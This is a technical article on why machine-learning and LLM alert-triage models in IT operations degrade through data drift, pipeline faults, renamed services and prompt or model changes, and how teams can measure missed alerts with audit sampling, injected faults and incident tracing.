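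Lyu and colleagues found that the monthly disk failure rate in public records from Backblaze, a cloud storage company, fell from 0.19% at the start of 2015 to 0.02% at the end. If failing disks otherwise looked the same, a model trained in January would, in December, assign a 20% risk to a disk whose true risk was only about 2.6%. The model would then raise too many alarms, which people notice. If failures became more common instead, the model would underestimate the risk and miss some of them.

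### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift can be sudden, as when a new release rewords hundreds of alerts. It can also be gradual, as when disks age or traffic grows by a few per cent a month. Some drift recurs, for example with a yearly sale or month-end invoicing.

Gradual drift is easy to overlook because each week looks much like the one before. A team can miss recurring drift if it tests its model at the wrong time of year. For example, an online shop that trains a model on data from January to June and tests it in July won't find out how well the model will work in December.

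Lyu and colleagues examined Backblaze's disk records and 29 days of data from a Google cluster of about 12,000 machines, which ran some 670,000 computing jobs. The two datasets changed at very different speeds. On the Google cluster, the correlations between inputs swung sharply from day to day. For instance, the correlation between a job's scheduling class and the processor capacity it requested was very weak in one period and moderate in another. Correlations in the disk records shifted slowly over the year. Growth in a disk's count of damaged, replaced sectors went from a moderate predictor of failure to a strong one, so the meaning of that input changed.

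Frequent retraining doesn't prevent sudden drops in accuracy. Mallick and colleagues followed two models on Microsoft's Azure platform. One was the network team's Scout, which was retrained weekly in this deployment and whose bad weeks Gao and colleagues had also reported. The other, which Microsoft retrained daily, predicted how heavily a new virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) would use its processor. Mallick and colleagues report accuracy drops of up to 40% relative to each model's best level, and attribute them to events such as system upgrades and changes in users' behaviour.

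### Which changes affect which decisions

Many ordinary engineering tasks can cause drift, and the people doing them may not know that a triage model depends on what they are changing. Sophos' *That Escalated Quickly* (2021), a paper on a model that ranks security alerts, warns that even the set of fields in an alert can change rapidly.

| Cause | What changes in the data | Decision most affected | What operators may see |
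|---|---|---|---|
| New release | New or reworded log lines and alert titles | Suppression, grouping | A flood of unfamiliar alerts, or unusual quiet |
| Renamed service | Familiar alerts under a name with no history | Suppression, severity, routing | Fewer notifications from one service |
| Migration to another platform | New normal values and new dependencies | Grouping, suppression | Strange merges, or incidents that split up |
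| Retired monitor | A missing measurement or companion alert | Routing, severity | Often nothing |
| Edited alert template | New wording for an old problem | Grouping | More and smaller groups, or a few very large ones |
| Edited threshold | An old title that covers a milder or worse condition | Suppression, severity | A jump or fall in the number of alerts |
| Added redundancy | The same alert, with less harm behind it | Severity | Complaints about needless urgent pages |
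| Reorganised teams | The same incident, with a different right team | Routing | More reassignments |
| Seasonal load | High measurements at predictable times | Suppression | Extra noise, or a real fault that passes for the usual peak |

Most of these symptoms are extra work, such as needless pages and reassignments. Few engineers will investigate a quiet week.

A retired monitor may leave no symptom if the software fills the gap, as the Scout did when it replaced missing measurements with their averages. The available measurements also changed in the Backblaze data. Lyu and colleagues used only the records from 2015, partly because the disks' self-monitoring data from 2013 and 2014 lacked measurements that their models needed, and later records contained a different set. A company running a live model can't limit itself to a year in which the fields stayed the same.

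Removing a backup system is more dangerous than adding redundancy, because the model has learned to ignore alerts that are now urgent. When redundancy is added, the old severity levels tend to cause too many pages.

### A renamed service loses its history

The following invented case shows how one small change can hide a whole service. A company's database "checkout-db" produced 400 alerts in six months, of which 12 were actionable. The suppression model scores each alert by the record of the service it came from. Because a short record is unreliable, the model blends it with the company-wide average:

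score = (a + k × b) / (n + k)

Here, n is the number of past alerts from the service, and a is how many of those were actionable. The company-wide share of actionable alerts, b, is 0.1%. The constant k, which determines how much weight that share gets, is 100. For checkout-db, the score is (12 + 0.1) / 500, or about 2.4%. The team hides alerts that score below 0.2%, so people see all the alerts from this database.

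When engineers move the database to new machines and rename it "orders-db", the faults and the alert titles stay the same, but the model finds no record under the new name. The score becomes (0 + 0.1) / 100, or 0.1%, and the model hides every alert from the database.

The model doesn't recover as new alerts arrive. Operators don't see suppressed alerts, so they can't act on them, and the company's software records each one as "no action taken". These records then count as evidence that such alerts need no action, and after 100 of them the score falls to 0.1 / 200, or 0.05%.

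At the old rate, the database produces about 67 alerts a month, of which two are actionable. If the team considers one miss as bad as 500 needless interruptions, hiding these alerts does as much harm as 1,000 needless interruptions a month and prevents only 65. Yet if the company has 50,000 alerts a month, the share that the model hides rises by only 0.13 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice on a chart.

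Retraining on recent data would make things worse, because the records under the old name would eventually fall outside the training period. The fix is to have the model treat both names as the same database, which brings the score back to roughly its old level.

The result also depends on how the model scores new names. If the company-wide share had been 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the renamed database would have started with that higher score, and people would have seen its alerts. They would have labelled the first few dozen, the model could have relearned the history, and the rename would have caused only a short burst of noise.

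*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a model for security alerts whose inputs include how analysts handled similar alerts. The paper presents this as a way to react quickly to new trends, which is plausible as long as analysts keep making the decisions. But the system can also triage alerts automatically, and the more it handles without an analyst, the fewer new analyst decisions it has to learn from.

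### When the data pipeline is at fault

A triage model may also start to make worse decisions because its data pipeline has broken. The pipeline is the software that collects measurements, converts them, looks up related records and delivers the results to the model. When it fails, the model's inputs change as they do in drift, often suddenly, even though the monitored systems and their faults have not changed.

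Suppose a model has learned that a response time of 2,000 milliseconds usually means trouble. After an update, the program that collects the data reports the same delay as 2 seconds, and the pipeline passes on the number without the unit. The model now rates every slowdown as trivial and hides the alerts. If the unit had changed from seconds to milliseconds instead, the model would have rated ordinary delays as severe, and someone would have complained within minutes.

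Late data can do similar damage. *Resilient Machine Learning* (2022) lists pipeline delays among the routine incidents that software teams have to plan for, and argues that they are harder to contain when a model is involved, because small changes in its inputs can cause large changes in its outputs. For example, if a model counts related alerts from the past ten minutes but the feed runs fifteen minutes behind, the count is always zero, and a spreading failure looks like a series of isolated alerts.

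Drift and pipeline faults need different repairs. After drift, the team may need new labels and a new model. After a pipeline fault, it should repair the pipeline and run the affected alerts through the model again. Suppose a fault causes response times to arrive in seconds instead of milliseconds. If the team retrains on that data, the model will learn to treat a value of 2 as dangerous, and it will fail again when somebody corrects the unit.

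A few checks can usually tell them apart:

- Compare the model's input with the original measurement. If they disagree, the pipeline is at fault.
- Look for impossible values, such as a negative delay or a processor load that is exactly zero on every machine.
- Check whether the change began when someone updated the pipeline, and whether it affects unrelated services at the same moment.

The word "drift" is confusing because people use it for both problems. PagerDuty, in an article about its own data team, counts changes in upstream data as a form of "model drift". *Drifter* (2023), a monitoring system from the advertising company Outbrain, checks the inputs of recommendation models for both drift and poor data quality, and is meant to help engineers find the cause. Using one tool for both is sensible, because whoever receives the warning doesn't yet know which problem it is.

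Distinguishing genuine changes from faults matters more when a model adapts automatically. Sophos says its training pipeline adjusts to new alert types and changed schemas without human intervention. This saves a lot of coordination between teams when the change is genuine. But if a field goes blank because a collector has crashed, such a pipeline could adapt to the blank field, and the crash might go unnoticed for longer.

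### How a random test hides the decline

Before launch, a team usually sets aside part of its old data to test the model. Many teams and researchers choose this part at random, so the model is trained and tested on different alerts from the same months. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the model handles alerts from a month it hasn't seen.

If the company in the invented example renamed its database to orders-db in April and drew the training and test sets at random from January to June, the training data would include alerts with the new name, and the model would pass the test. If the team instead trained the model on January to March and tested it on April to June, the test would include a name that was missing from the training data, as real use would.

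Random splitting can also put alerts from the same incident in both the training and test sets. Suppose an incident set off three alerts, and the team randomly assigns 70% of all alerts to the training set and the rest to the test set. For any of the three that is in the test set, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The model can then classify the test alert correctly using details specific to that incident, which won't help it with new incidents.

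Lyu and colleagues measured the effect on models that predict failing jobs on the Google cluster and failing disks at Backblaze. When they split the data randomly, using 70% for training, the models ranked failures above non-failures with an average AUC of 0.98 for jobs and 0.99 for disks. When all the training data came before the test data, the average AUC was 0.94 for jobs and 0.91 for disks.

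A lower score doesn't by itself prove that the higher one was wrong, so the researchers added a more generous comparison. For each of 15,000 test jobs and 150,000 disk samples, they trained a separate model on everything that had finished before that case, which is all the past data a model in real use could have. On the Google data, random forests tested with a random split still scored higher on all three measures. Their advantage must have come from training on data from after the test cases.

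In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues treated the later half of each dataset as future data. They trained and tested five types of model on the earlier half, split either randomly or by time, and then checked how closely the test results matched each model's performance on the later half. The table shows the AUC of a tuned random forest that predicts disk failures.

| How they split the earlier half | AUC in the test | AUC on the later half | Overestimate |
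|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.986 | 0.923 | 0.063 |
| By time | 0.934 | 0.927 | 0.007 |

The two models did about equally well in the later months, so the random split had created a false expectation of the model's performance without making the model worse. Across all five types of model and both datasets, the most misleading tests used random splits and the most reliable ones used time-ordered splits.

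Small differences in AUC can accompany large differences in missed failures. Lyu and colleagues also report the shares of right and wrong predictions for their best random forests on the Google jobs, which imply recall of about 74% in the random test and 55% in the time-ordered test. An operator who relied on the random test would expect the model to miss about one failing job in four, but the time-ordered test suggests it would miss almost one in two.

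Log analysis has the same problem. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) tested several detectors on logs from an industrial system and on a public dataset, using both a random split and a time-ordered one. Most detectors did worse with the time-ordered split. A lack of examples can't explain the difference, because the amount of training data was the same for both splits. On the industrial logs, the best two detectors, LogAnomaly and DeepLog, reached F1 scores of 77.2% and 77.0%.

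Splitting by date isn't enough if information from the future gets in some other way. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) describes several such leaks, and three of them matter for alerts:

- Some records reach their final form only later. An engineer may correct an alert's severity after the incident, so a model that trains on the corrected value uses information it won't have when the alert fires.
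- Actionable alerts are rare, so a team may duplicate them to balance its data. If it does this before splitting, copies of the same alert end up in both sets.
- A team may rescale its measurements using the average of the whole dataset, which includes the test period.

Even specialists can overlook the last of these. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) repeated part of Lyu and colleagues' work, but scaled the inputs using only the earlier period. They point out that the original used the whole dataset. The leak probably made little difference to the decision-tree models, which depend on the order of the values, not their scale, but it could have affected the neural networks.

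A single time-ordered test gives one figure for the whole period after training, so a team has to test a model on successive periods to see how its performance changes over time. Lyu and colleagues trained a model on each day of the Google data and tested it on the next day. Depending on the type of model, the error rate changed significantly on 17 to 19 of 27 days. In the worst case, it quadrupled. On the disk data, which they divided into months, 4 to 11 of the 11 month-to-month changes were significant.

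Those counts include changes too small to matter. With almost 600,000 disk samples a month, even a rise in the error rate from 0.30% to 0.33% would be statistically significant. The researchers also estimated each model's starting error by splitting its training period at random, so some of the measured change may come from the same overestimate they found elsewhere.

Recent research on operations models uses the stricter approach. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) divides the Google cluster data into 28 one-day periods, the Backblaze data into 36 one-month periods, and data from an Alibaba cluster into eight one-week periods. It trains the initial models on the first half of the periods, then introduces the rest one at a time in chronological order.

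### What a new software version does to log detectors

Many alerts come from programs that search logs for unusual lines, and a software update can change the wording of the logs. In *EvLog*, Huo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how such detectors perform after an update. They ran the same 22 kinds of task on an old and a new version of Spark and Hadoop, two widely used programs for processing large amounts of data. They also introduced 18 types of fault, such as stopped processes and lost network connections. The tests produced 6.7 million log lines, and two engineers marked about 70,000 of them as signs of a fault.

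Between Spark 2.4.0 and 3.0.3, developers changed almost a quarter of the logging statements, the places in the program that write a log line. Most of these changes added or removed statements that rarely produced output. Developers reworded only 1.49% of the statements, but those statements ran often and accounted for 8.75% of all log lines.

Reworded log lines were enough to make the older detectors useless. DeepLog, for example, reduces each line to a template by removing variable parts such as machine names. A neural network then predicts which templates are likely to come next, and DeepLog flags any line whose template isn't among them. A reworded line has a template the network has never seen, so DeepLog flags it every time.

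The table gives precision and recall for detectors trained on the old version and tested on the old or the new one. EvLog is the researchers' own method.

| Detector | Spark, old version | Spark, new version | Hadoop, old version | Hadoop, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 86.2% / 95.2% | 1.7% / 94.7% | 91.3% / 98.5% | 38.6% / 99.9% |
| LogAnomaly | 93.1% / 93.9% | 2.0% / 92.3% | 92.6% / 99.4% | 38.9% / 99.8% |
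| EvLog | 97.0% / 97.4% | 92.2% / 70.0% | 94.5% / 98.2% | 77.0% / 94.1% |

DeepLog's recall barely changed, but its precision on Spark fell sharply. It still found 95 of every 100 lines that pointed to a fault, but it also flagged roughly 5,500 harmless lines. These false alarms were about 8% of all lines in the new version, close to the share of lines that developers had reworded.

EvLog avoids most of these false alarms because it doesn't use templates. It uses a language model to convert each log line into numbers that represent its meaning, then flags lines that are far from the normal ones. A reworded line usually stays close to the original. On the new version of Spark, Huo and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.795 for EvLog and 0.032 for DeepLog.

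EvLog's errors are harder to notice, however. On the new version of Spark, it missed 30% of the lines that pointed to a fault, compared with less than 3% on the old one. An operator using DeepLog would know within minutes that the update had broken something, but the screen would look normal to an operator using EvLog.

The researchers also used a higher threshold for flagging a line when they tested EvLog on a different version of the software, which probably reduced both its false alarms and its recall. An operator doing the same would have to know that a new version had arrived and raise the threshold in time. When the researchers altered 30% of the Spark lines by adding, deleting or replacing a common word, EvLog's F1 score was 0.42. When they rearranged, repeated or removed lines instead, it was 0.86.

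Not every change in the logs makes a detector worse. *LLM meets ML* (2024) tested FlexLog, which combines an LLM with conventional machine learning, against other detectors on logs with artificial changes. On one dataset, only FlexLog and another detector, LightAD, maintained their performance as more log sequences were altered. On another, none of five detectors trained on labelled examples showed a clear decline. The researchers suggest that the changes were too small to matter. Even with 30% of the sequences altered, more than half of the alterations involved a single template.

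Whether drift causes false alarms or missed alerts therefore depends largely on how a model handles unfamiliar input. DeepLog treats it as a fault, which produces false alarms. The suppression model in the renamed-service example treated it as an average alert and, because the average alert was noise, suppressed it. A flood of false alarms can also lead to missed alerts if the team mutes them and a suppression model then learns from the muted alerts.

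These experiments show that operations data drift and that random tests miss the drift, but they cover failing jobs, failing disks and unusual log lines, so they don't show how quickly a suppression model loses recall. When a disk fails, the failure itself serves as the label, but a suppressed alert usually gets no label. AlertGuardian and COLA do hide or group alerts, but their published tests were too short to reveal a gradual decline.

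### How LLM triage changes while the infrastructure stays the same

An LLM's decision about an alert depends on the alert, the model version, the prompt (the company's written instructions to the model) and any documents the software retrieves for it. The last three can change even when the servers, services and alert rules don't. A new model version isn't strictly drift in P(X, Y), because the alerts and their right answers stay the same. But the operator faces the same problem, since decisions get worse and no error appears.

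Most companies rent their LLM from a provider. If their software requests a model by a general name instead of a fixed version, the provider can replace the model behind that name. Requesting a fixed version only delays the change, because providers eventually retire old models. Changing the model can have a large effect. TickIt's recall was less than half as high with a smaller model, though that was a deliberate swap between very different models, and an ordinary update would probably change recall less.

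A new version of a triage model can agree with the old one on almost every alert and still miss many more of the actionable ones. Suppose 100 of a month's 10,000 alerts are actionable, and the old version notified people of 90 of them. The new version makes the same decision on 99% of all alerts, so it changes 100 decisions. If 30 of those changes hide actionable alerts that the old version showed, and the other 70 affect non-actionable alerts, recall falls from 90% to 60%.

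A prompt edit can do similar damage, and it may look too trivial to test. Suppose engineers complain about notifications for problems that are already over, so a colleague adds "Ignore alerts that have cleared" to the prompt. The complaints stop, but the LLM now also ignores a database that drops out for ninety seconds every night, along with every other fault that comes and goes before it becomes permanent.

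A team can check for both kinds of change by running the same stored alerts through the old and new set-ups and comparing the decisions, especially on alerts known to be actionable. It should run each set-up more than once, because an LLM can give different answers to the same alert. *LLM meets ML* doesn't test the effect of provider updates, which would require keeping the logs fixed and varying the model, because it varies the logs.

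Outdated documents are harder to catch. Many LLM triage systems search a store of runbooks, which are instructions for handling particular alerts, and add the best matches to the prompt. Suppose a runbook says that losing one database copy needs no action because two others remain. The company later cuts back to a single spare and rewrites the runbook, but then someone re-imports an old folder and the search starts returning the previous version. The next time a copy is lost, the LLM hides the alert and explains, quoting the old runbook accurately, that two copies remain. Anyone who checks the explanation against that runbook will find that they agree. The LLM will also pass a test that replays stored alerts from before the cutback, because the old runbook was right for those alerts.

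## Measuring what the model missed

To find out whether a triage model has got worse, an operator needs to know how many actionable alerts it misses. People read the alerts the model shows and can record whether each one needed action, but usually nobody reads the alerts it hides, so those get no label.

### Why ordinary records don't give recall

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem and have mostly studied it outside IT. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for the hearing or committed another crime. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives an example closer to alert triage, a child-abuse hotline where staff learn the outcomes of only the calls they chose to follow up.

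*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula:

Y = Z × Y*

For alerts, the true label Y* is 1 if the alert was actionable and 0 if it wasn't. Z is 1 if the model showed the alert and 0 if it hid it. Y is the recorded label, which is 0 both for a harmless alert that someone checked and for an actionable alert that the model hid. An operator who treats Y as the true label will therefore count every miss as a correct suppression.

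Suppose drift has cut recall from 95% to 80% in the invented service where the model hides 80,000 of 100,000 alerts a month. The model now misses 100 of the 500 actionable alerts instead of 25. The team knows from its records that 400 of the alerts people saw were actionable, but not how many of the 80,000 hidden alerts were. As far as the team can tell, recall could be anywhere from 0.5% (400/80,400) to 100%.

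Statisticians can correct for missing answers if two conditions hold: whether an alert was hidden depends only on recorded information, and every kind of alert had some chance of being shown. A judge may break the first condition by reacting to something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down. A suppression model can meet it if the company logs all the model's inputs, but a fixed threshold breaks the second condition because people never see alerts that score below it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) similarly warns that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain all the relevant information.

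Other methods compare several decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research that used the almost random assignment of bail cases to strict and lenient judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, which reveals outcomes that would otherwise be hidden. Another method assumes that when several decision-makers consistently reject similar cases, those cases would have turned out negative. Neither method works well for a single triage model, because even 10,000 decisions to hide the same type of alert come from one decision-maker. The team therefore has to deliberately collect labels for some hidden alerts.

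### Figures that improve while misses increase

Without those labels, a team may judge its model by the number of pages, the number of incidents and the time it takes to resolve them. All three can improve when the model misses more. In an invented example, a company records 100 incidents in a month. Eighty are sudden failures that take 30 minutes each to resolve, and 20 are slow-building faults that take three hours each, so the average is 60 minutes. The model then starts hiding all alerts for half of the slow-building faults. Customers put up with the poor service, and nobody opens incidents for these faults.

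The company now records 90 incidents, 10% fewer than before, and the average resolution time has fallen by 22% to about 47 minutes. Engineers also get fewer pages. But the systems fail as often as before, and nobody repairs ten of the faults.

If customers do complain, the recorded time to mitigation depends on whether the team counts from the start of the fault or from its detection. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of incidents in systems that run AI models, counts from the start of the fault. If a customer reports a hidden fault after five hours and engineers fix it in 30 minutes, the time to mitigation is five and a half hours by this method and 30 minutes when counted from detection.

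Acknowledgement times can mislead too. Microsoft's SRE agent acknowledges new alerts automatically, so the average time to acknowledge can fall to about a minute even if no person has looked at any of them.

Faster diagnosis doesn't rule out misses either. CiOL's *Zoho Corp's ManageEngine Rolls Out AI Tools to Tackle IT Alert Floods* reports an internal case in which diagnosis took five to ten minutes instead of almost an hour. That time saving could be real even if the software also hid real faults.

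The usual way of counting false alarms can mislabel real warnings. In *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, a study of monitoring at Microsoft, Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023) counted a monitor's report as a false alarm if engineers didn't investigate it. They also found that in many cases a monitor had detected a less severe incident before an outage, but the on-call engineer took no action, partly because nothing explained why the alert had fired. If engineers ignore such a warning altogether, it counts as a false alarm under this definition, and a model trained on that label would learn to suppress similar warnings.

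### How many hidden alerts to review

An audit sample is a random set of suppressed alerts that people judge. The software must therefore keep each suppressed alert with the model's score, the model version and the measurements from the time of the alert.

The review can be part of an existing meeting. In Help Net Security's *The uptime questions every engineering leader should ask this week* (2026), Mattias Geniar describes a hosting company where the whole team met every Monday to go over the past week's alerts. To reduce notifications outside working hours, they asked whether each alert was useful, needed action and had the right severity. A team with a suppression model could also review some of the hidden alerts in such a meeting.

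The number of reviews depends on p, the share of hidden alerts that are actionable. The chance that n random reviews find no miss at all is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Before the drift, p is 25/80,000, or about 0.03%, and the team needs about 9,600 reviews. After the drift, p is 0.125% and the team needs about 2,400. At two minutes per alert, that is 320 hours of work before the drift and 80 hours after it. (The formula slightly overstates the work, because reviewers never draw the same alert twice. The exact figure before the drift is about 9,000.)

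Many misses can remain even when a review finds none. By the same formula, if n reviews find no miss, the team can be 95% confident that the true share of misses is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the team checks 800 of the 80,000 hidden alerts and finds no misses, the share could still be as high as 0.375%, or 300 misses. With 400 actionable alerts shown to people, recall could be as low as 57%.

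A single miss doesn't prove that the model has drifted, either. On average, 2,400 reviews find 0.75 misses before the drift and 3 after it. A team that raised the alarm at the first miss would raise a false alarm in 53% of healthy months. Waiting for three misses would cut that to 4%, but the team would then overlook the drift in 42% of the months after it.

Small samples give even worse estimates. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) considers a random sample that contains one rare error on average. Such a sample has a 37% chance of containing no errors and a 26% chance of containing at least two, in which case the estimate is at least double the true value. The same odds apply to a uniform random sample of 800 hidden alerts taken after the drift, which contains one miss on average.

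### Looking where misses are likely

The paper's solution is to sample more cases where errors are likely, then correct for the oversampling in the calculation. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses a similar method, importance sampling, to test classifiers on rare categories with few labels.

Suppose 8,000 of the 80,000 hidden alerts scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses. If the team spends its 800 reviews on these alerts, it will find about 8 misses instead of 1. Because it reviews one in ten of them, it counts each miss as ten and estimates 80 misses in the group. In general, each miss counts as 1 divided by the alert's chance of being selected for review.

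About 1% of the alerts in this group are actionable. That is five times the 0.2% threshold that the team's costs imply, so the model shouldn't hide any alerts in this group.

However, these reviews don't cover the other 72,000 hidden alerts, which contain the remaining 20 misses. If the team moved 200 of its 800 reviews there, it would have a 95% chance of finding no misses. In that case, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 1,080 misses.

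This gap matters because a model can score actionable alerts far below the threshold. In the earlier example, the score of the renamed database, orders-db, would fall from 0.1% to 0.02% after 400 hidden alerts, so a sample of near-threshold alerts would soon exclude it. Yet about two of its 67 alerts each month are actionable, and someone who read all 67 would probably notice. The team should therefore sample some alerts from every service and every alert type, and more from those with new names or a sudden rise in hidden alerts.

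### Reviewers who disagree or know the outcome

When misses are rare, even a few reviewer errors can distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless alerts as actionable, then in 2,400 reviews after the drift they would report about 12 false misses along with the 3 real ones, and the estimate would be about five times the true value. Someone with more time and better access to the records should check every reported miss.

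Reviewers can also overlook real misses. To measure this, the team can mix in alerts that it already knows were actionable. If the reviewers recognise 40 out of 50, they probably overlook about a fifth of the real misses too.

High agreement between reviewers may mean little. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of the same 1,000 alerts as actionable, but only five appear on both lists. They agree on 99% of the alerts because almost all of them are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

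kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.01² + 0.99², or 98.02%, so kappa is only about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ganatra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95, but their annotators were sorting repairs into categories and could read completed incident reports. A reviewer of a hidden alert may have only the alert and a few old measurements. The team should let reviewers answer "can't tell" and should count those answers separately, because counting them as harmless would hide some misses.

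An LLM can do the first reading, but people still need to check its answers. Ganatra and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an early LLM, sort the repairs. It was 72.9% accurate, so they checked by hand every LLM label they used. Current models would probably do better, but an LLM that reviews its own suppressions is likely to repeat its mistakes.

Knowing what happened next also affects people's judgement. A vague alert looks obvious to a reviewer who knows that an outage followed. If nothing followed, the reviewer may dismiss a real fault that cleared by luck. It helps to first show reviewers only the information available when the alert fired, without the model's score or decision, and ask whether someone should have looked into it. The team can then reveal the outcome and ask whether there was a fault that needed action. The first answer shows whether anyone could have recognised the problem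 at the time, and the second determines whether the alert counts as a miss.

### Tracing back from incidents that people found

Sometimes a customer or an engineer notices a fault before any alert has reached the right person. The team can then work backwards from the incident:

1. Find out when the fault began, which may be long before anyone reported it.
2. List all alerts since then from the affected service and the services it depends on, including those that the model hid, rated too low, sent to another team or merged into another incident.
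3. Decide which of these alerts the fault caused.
4. Record what the model did with each one, or that no alert fired.
5. Look for other alerts that the model may have treated in the same way.

The last step can reveal a wider problem. After a user reported a fault in March 2024, the incident-alerting software vendor Spike used its own anomaly detector for incident data to check whether other customers were affected.

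Tracing back takes little work because people find so few incidents first. In Ganatra and colleagues' data, monitors detected 96.7% of incidents, leaving about one in thirty for people to find. Deciding which hidden alerts are related to an incident is harder. About 10% of customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times as long to detect as the average monitor-reported one. If monitors took ten minutes on average, those incidents would take more than seven and a half hours. The invented service hides about 110 alerts an hour, so the team would have roughly 850 to consider, and some would seem related by chance.

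This procedure gives a minimum number of misses. If the team traces 12 hidden actionable alerts in the month after the drift, recall can't be higher than 400/412, or about 97%. It could be much lower, because the team can't trace alerts from faults that nobody noticed. A month with no such incidents may mean that the model missed little, or just that customers didn't complain.

### Test alerts and injected faults

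A team can also create cases where it knows the right answer in advance. The simplest is a test alert that should make somebody's phone ring. If an alert fires but the notification doesn't work as expected, Microsoft's *Troubleshooting problems in Azure Monitor alerts* advises customers to start by testing the "action group", the settings that determine who gets notified and how. A team that runs such a test every day can find a broken notification before a real alert goes missing.

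The test should include the person who receives the alert. LogicMonitor, a monitoring vendor, describes a weekend when no one was alerted for over an hour after the first alerts fired. One of several problems was that the on-call engineer knew he would be unreachable and relied on automatic escalation to a colleague. A test that requires a reply would also check whether someone can be reached.

A test alert titled "test" may show only that delivery works, because the triage model may treat it differently from a real alert. To test the model, engineers can inject a fault, such as stopping one copy of a service or filling a disk, and check whether the resulting alerts reach the right person with the right severity. They need far fewer injected faults than alert reviews, because every fault should produce an actionable alert. If all of 60 injected faults reach someone, the miss rate for such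 faults is below about 5% by the rule of three. With 20 faults, a model with 95% recall would miss about one, and a model with 80% recall would miss about four.

These figures cover only the kinds of fault that engineers thought of and were willing to cause, so a model can pass every test and still hide a rare fault that nobody tried. Injected faults are most useful straight after a known change. Injecting one on orders-db on the day of the renaming would have shown that the model was hiding every alert from the database. The team should mark the resulting alerts in its records so that it can keep them out of the training data.

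### Letting some alerts through, or running a second model

A team can turn off suppression for a random sample of alerts. Suppose it notifies engineers of 1% of the alerts that the model would have hidden, which is 800 a month. After the drift, about one of these would be actionable. A uniform audit sample of 800 would find about as many, but here the engineer sees the alert while the fault is still present, so the alert is easier to judge and the fault may be fixed in time.

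The slice causes about 800 interruptions a month. If a miss is as bad as 500 needless interruptions, the slice also prevents harm equal to 500, so the net burden on the team is about 300 interruptions a month. Choosing at random gives every kind of alert some chance of being shown, which a fixed threshold doesn't. Recipients shouldn't know which alerts belong to the slice, because they may take those less seriously.

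Operators can also run a second model in parallel on the same alerts. The software records the second model's decisions without acting on them, and people then review the alerts that the live model hid but the second model would have shown.

In principle, the team can estimate the total number of actionable alerts from the overlap between the two models. Suppose the live model showed 400 actionable alerts, and the second model would have shown 450, including 360 (90%) of the live model's 400. If the models make unrelated mistakes, the second model's 450 are also 90% of all actionable alerts, so the total is 500 and the live model missed 100.

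But two models trained on the same records probably share many mistakes. If the second found all 400 of the live model's alerts and 50 more, this calculation would give a total of 450 and leave out the 50 alerts that both missed. A second model is therefore better for comparing two versions than for estimating how many alerts either one misses.

### Choosing between the procedures

The table shows what each procedure would involve for the invented service.

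| Procedure | Work per month | What the team learns | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform audit sample | 2,400 reviews, about 80 hours | Rough number of misses | Problems confined to one small service |
| Weighted audit sample | 800 reviews, about 27 hours | Better estimate where misses are likely | Mistakes the model is confident about |
| Tracing back | A search for each incident that people found | Minimum number of misses, with causes | Faults that nobody noticed |
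| Injected faults | 20 tests | Recall on the chosen faults | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Random slice | 800 extra notifications | Rough number of misses, judged live | Rare types of alert |
| Second model | Review of disagreements | Which version misses more | Mistakes that both models make |

A team with little time should start by tracing back, because it takes the least work and the faults it covers have already caused trouble. A daily test alert also takes little work, and it reveals a failure that would block every notification. The next step is a weighted audit sample that includes some alerts from every service. A random slice suits services where a few extra notifications do little harm. A second model is most useful when the team is about to replace its current model.

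### How cloud incidents escape detection

Most published research on missed incidents covers faults that monitors failed to report, not alerts that a model hid. Ganatra and colleagues started with 973 repairs to monitoring that Microsoft teams made after incidents in 2022. They analysed 579 of them to find out what had been wrong:

| Problem | Share of repairs | Share of these incidents that led to an outage |
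|---|---|---|
| No monitor or alert for the situation | 40.4% | 25.8% |
| Missing or unsuitable measurement | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Wrong alerting logic, such as a threshold set too high | 12.8% | 41.3% |
| Existing monitor didn't cover the case | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| Documentation and other problems | 6.4% | 42.5% |
| Faulty monitor configuration | 5.9% | 26.7% |

(The remaining 6.4% turned out not to be monitoring problems.)

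A missing monitor was the most common problem, but incidents with wrong alerting logic led to outages more often. This may be because teams write alerts for the parts of a service that matter most. About 5% of all repairs changed an alert's severity or added a more severe alert, and the errors they fixed are the closest to a triage model's mistakes.

Incidents reported by customers took 10.7 times as long to detect as those reported by monitors, and 3.75 times as long to mitigate. Better monitoring might not close the whole gap, because the faults that monitors miss may be harder to recognise.

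The 96.7% detection rate is probably too high. It includes monitor reports that nobody investigated. If these were half of all monitor reports, excluding them would lower the rate to 93.6%. The rate also leaves out faults that neither a monitor nor a person reported. Studies based on post-mortems, the reports that teams write after serious incidents, are even more selective. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Satarin, 2023) summarises a study of 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, all severe and with a complete post-mortem.

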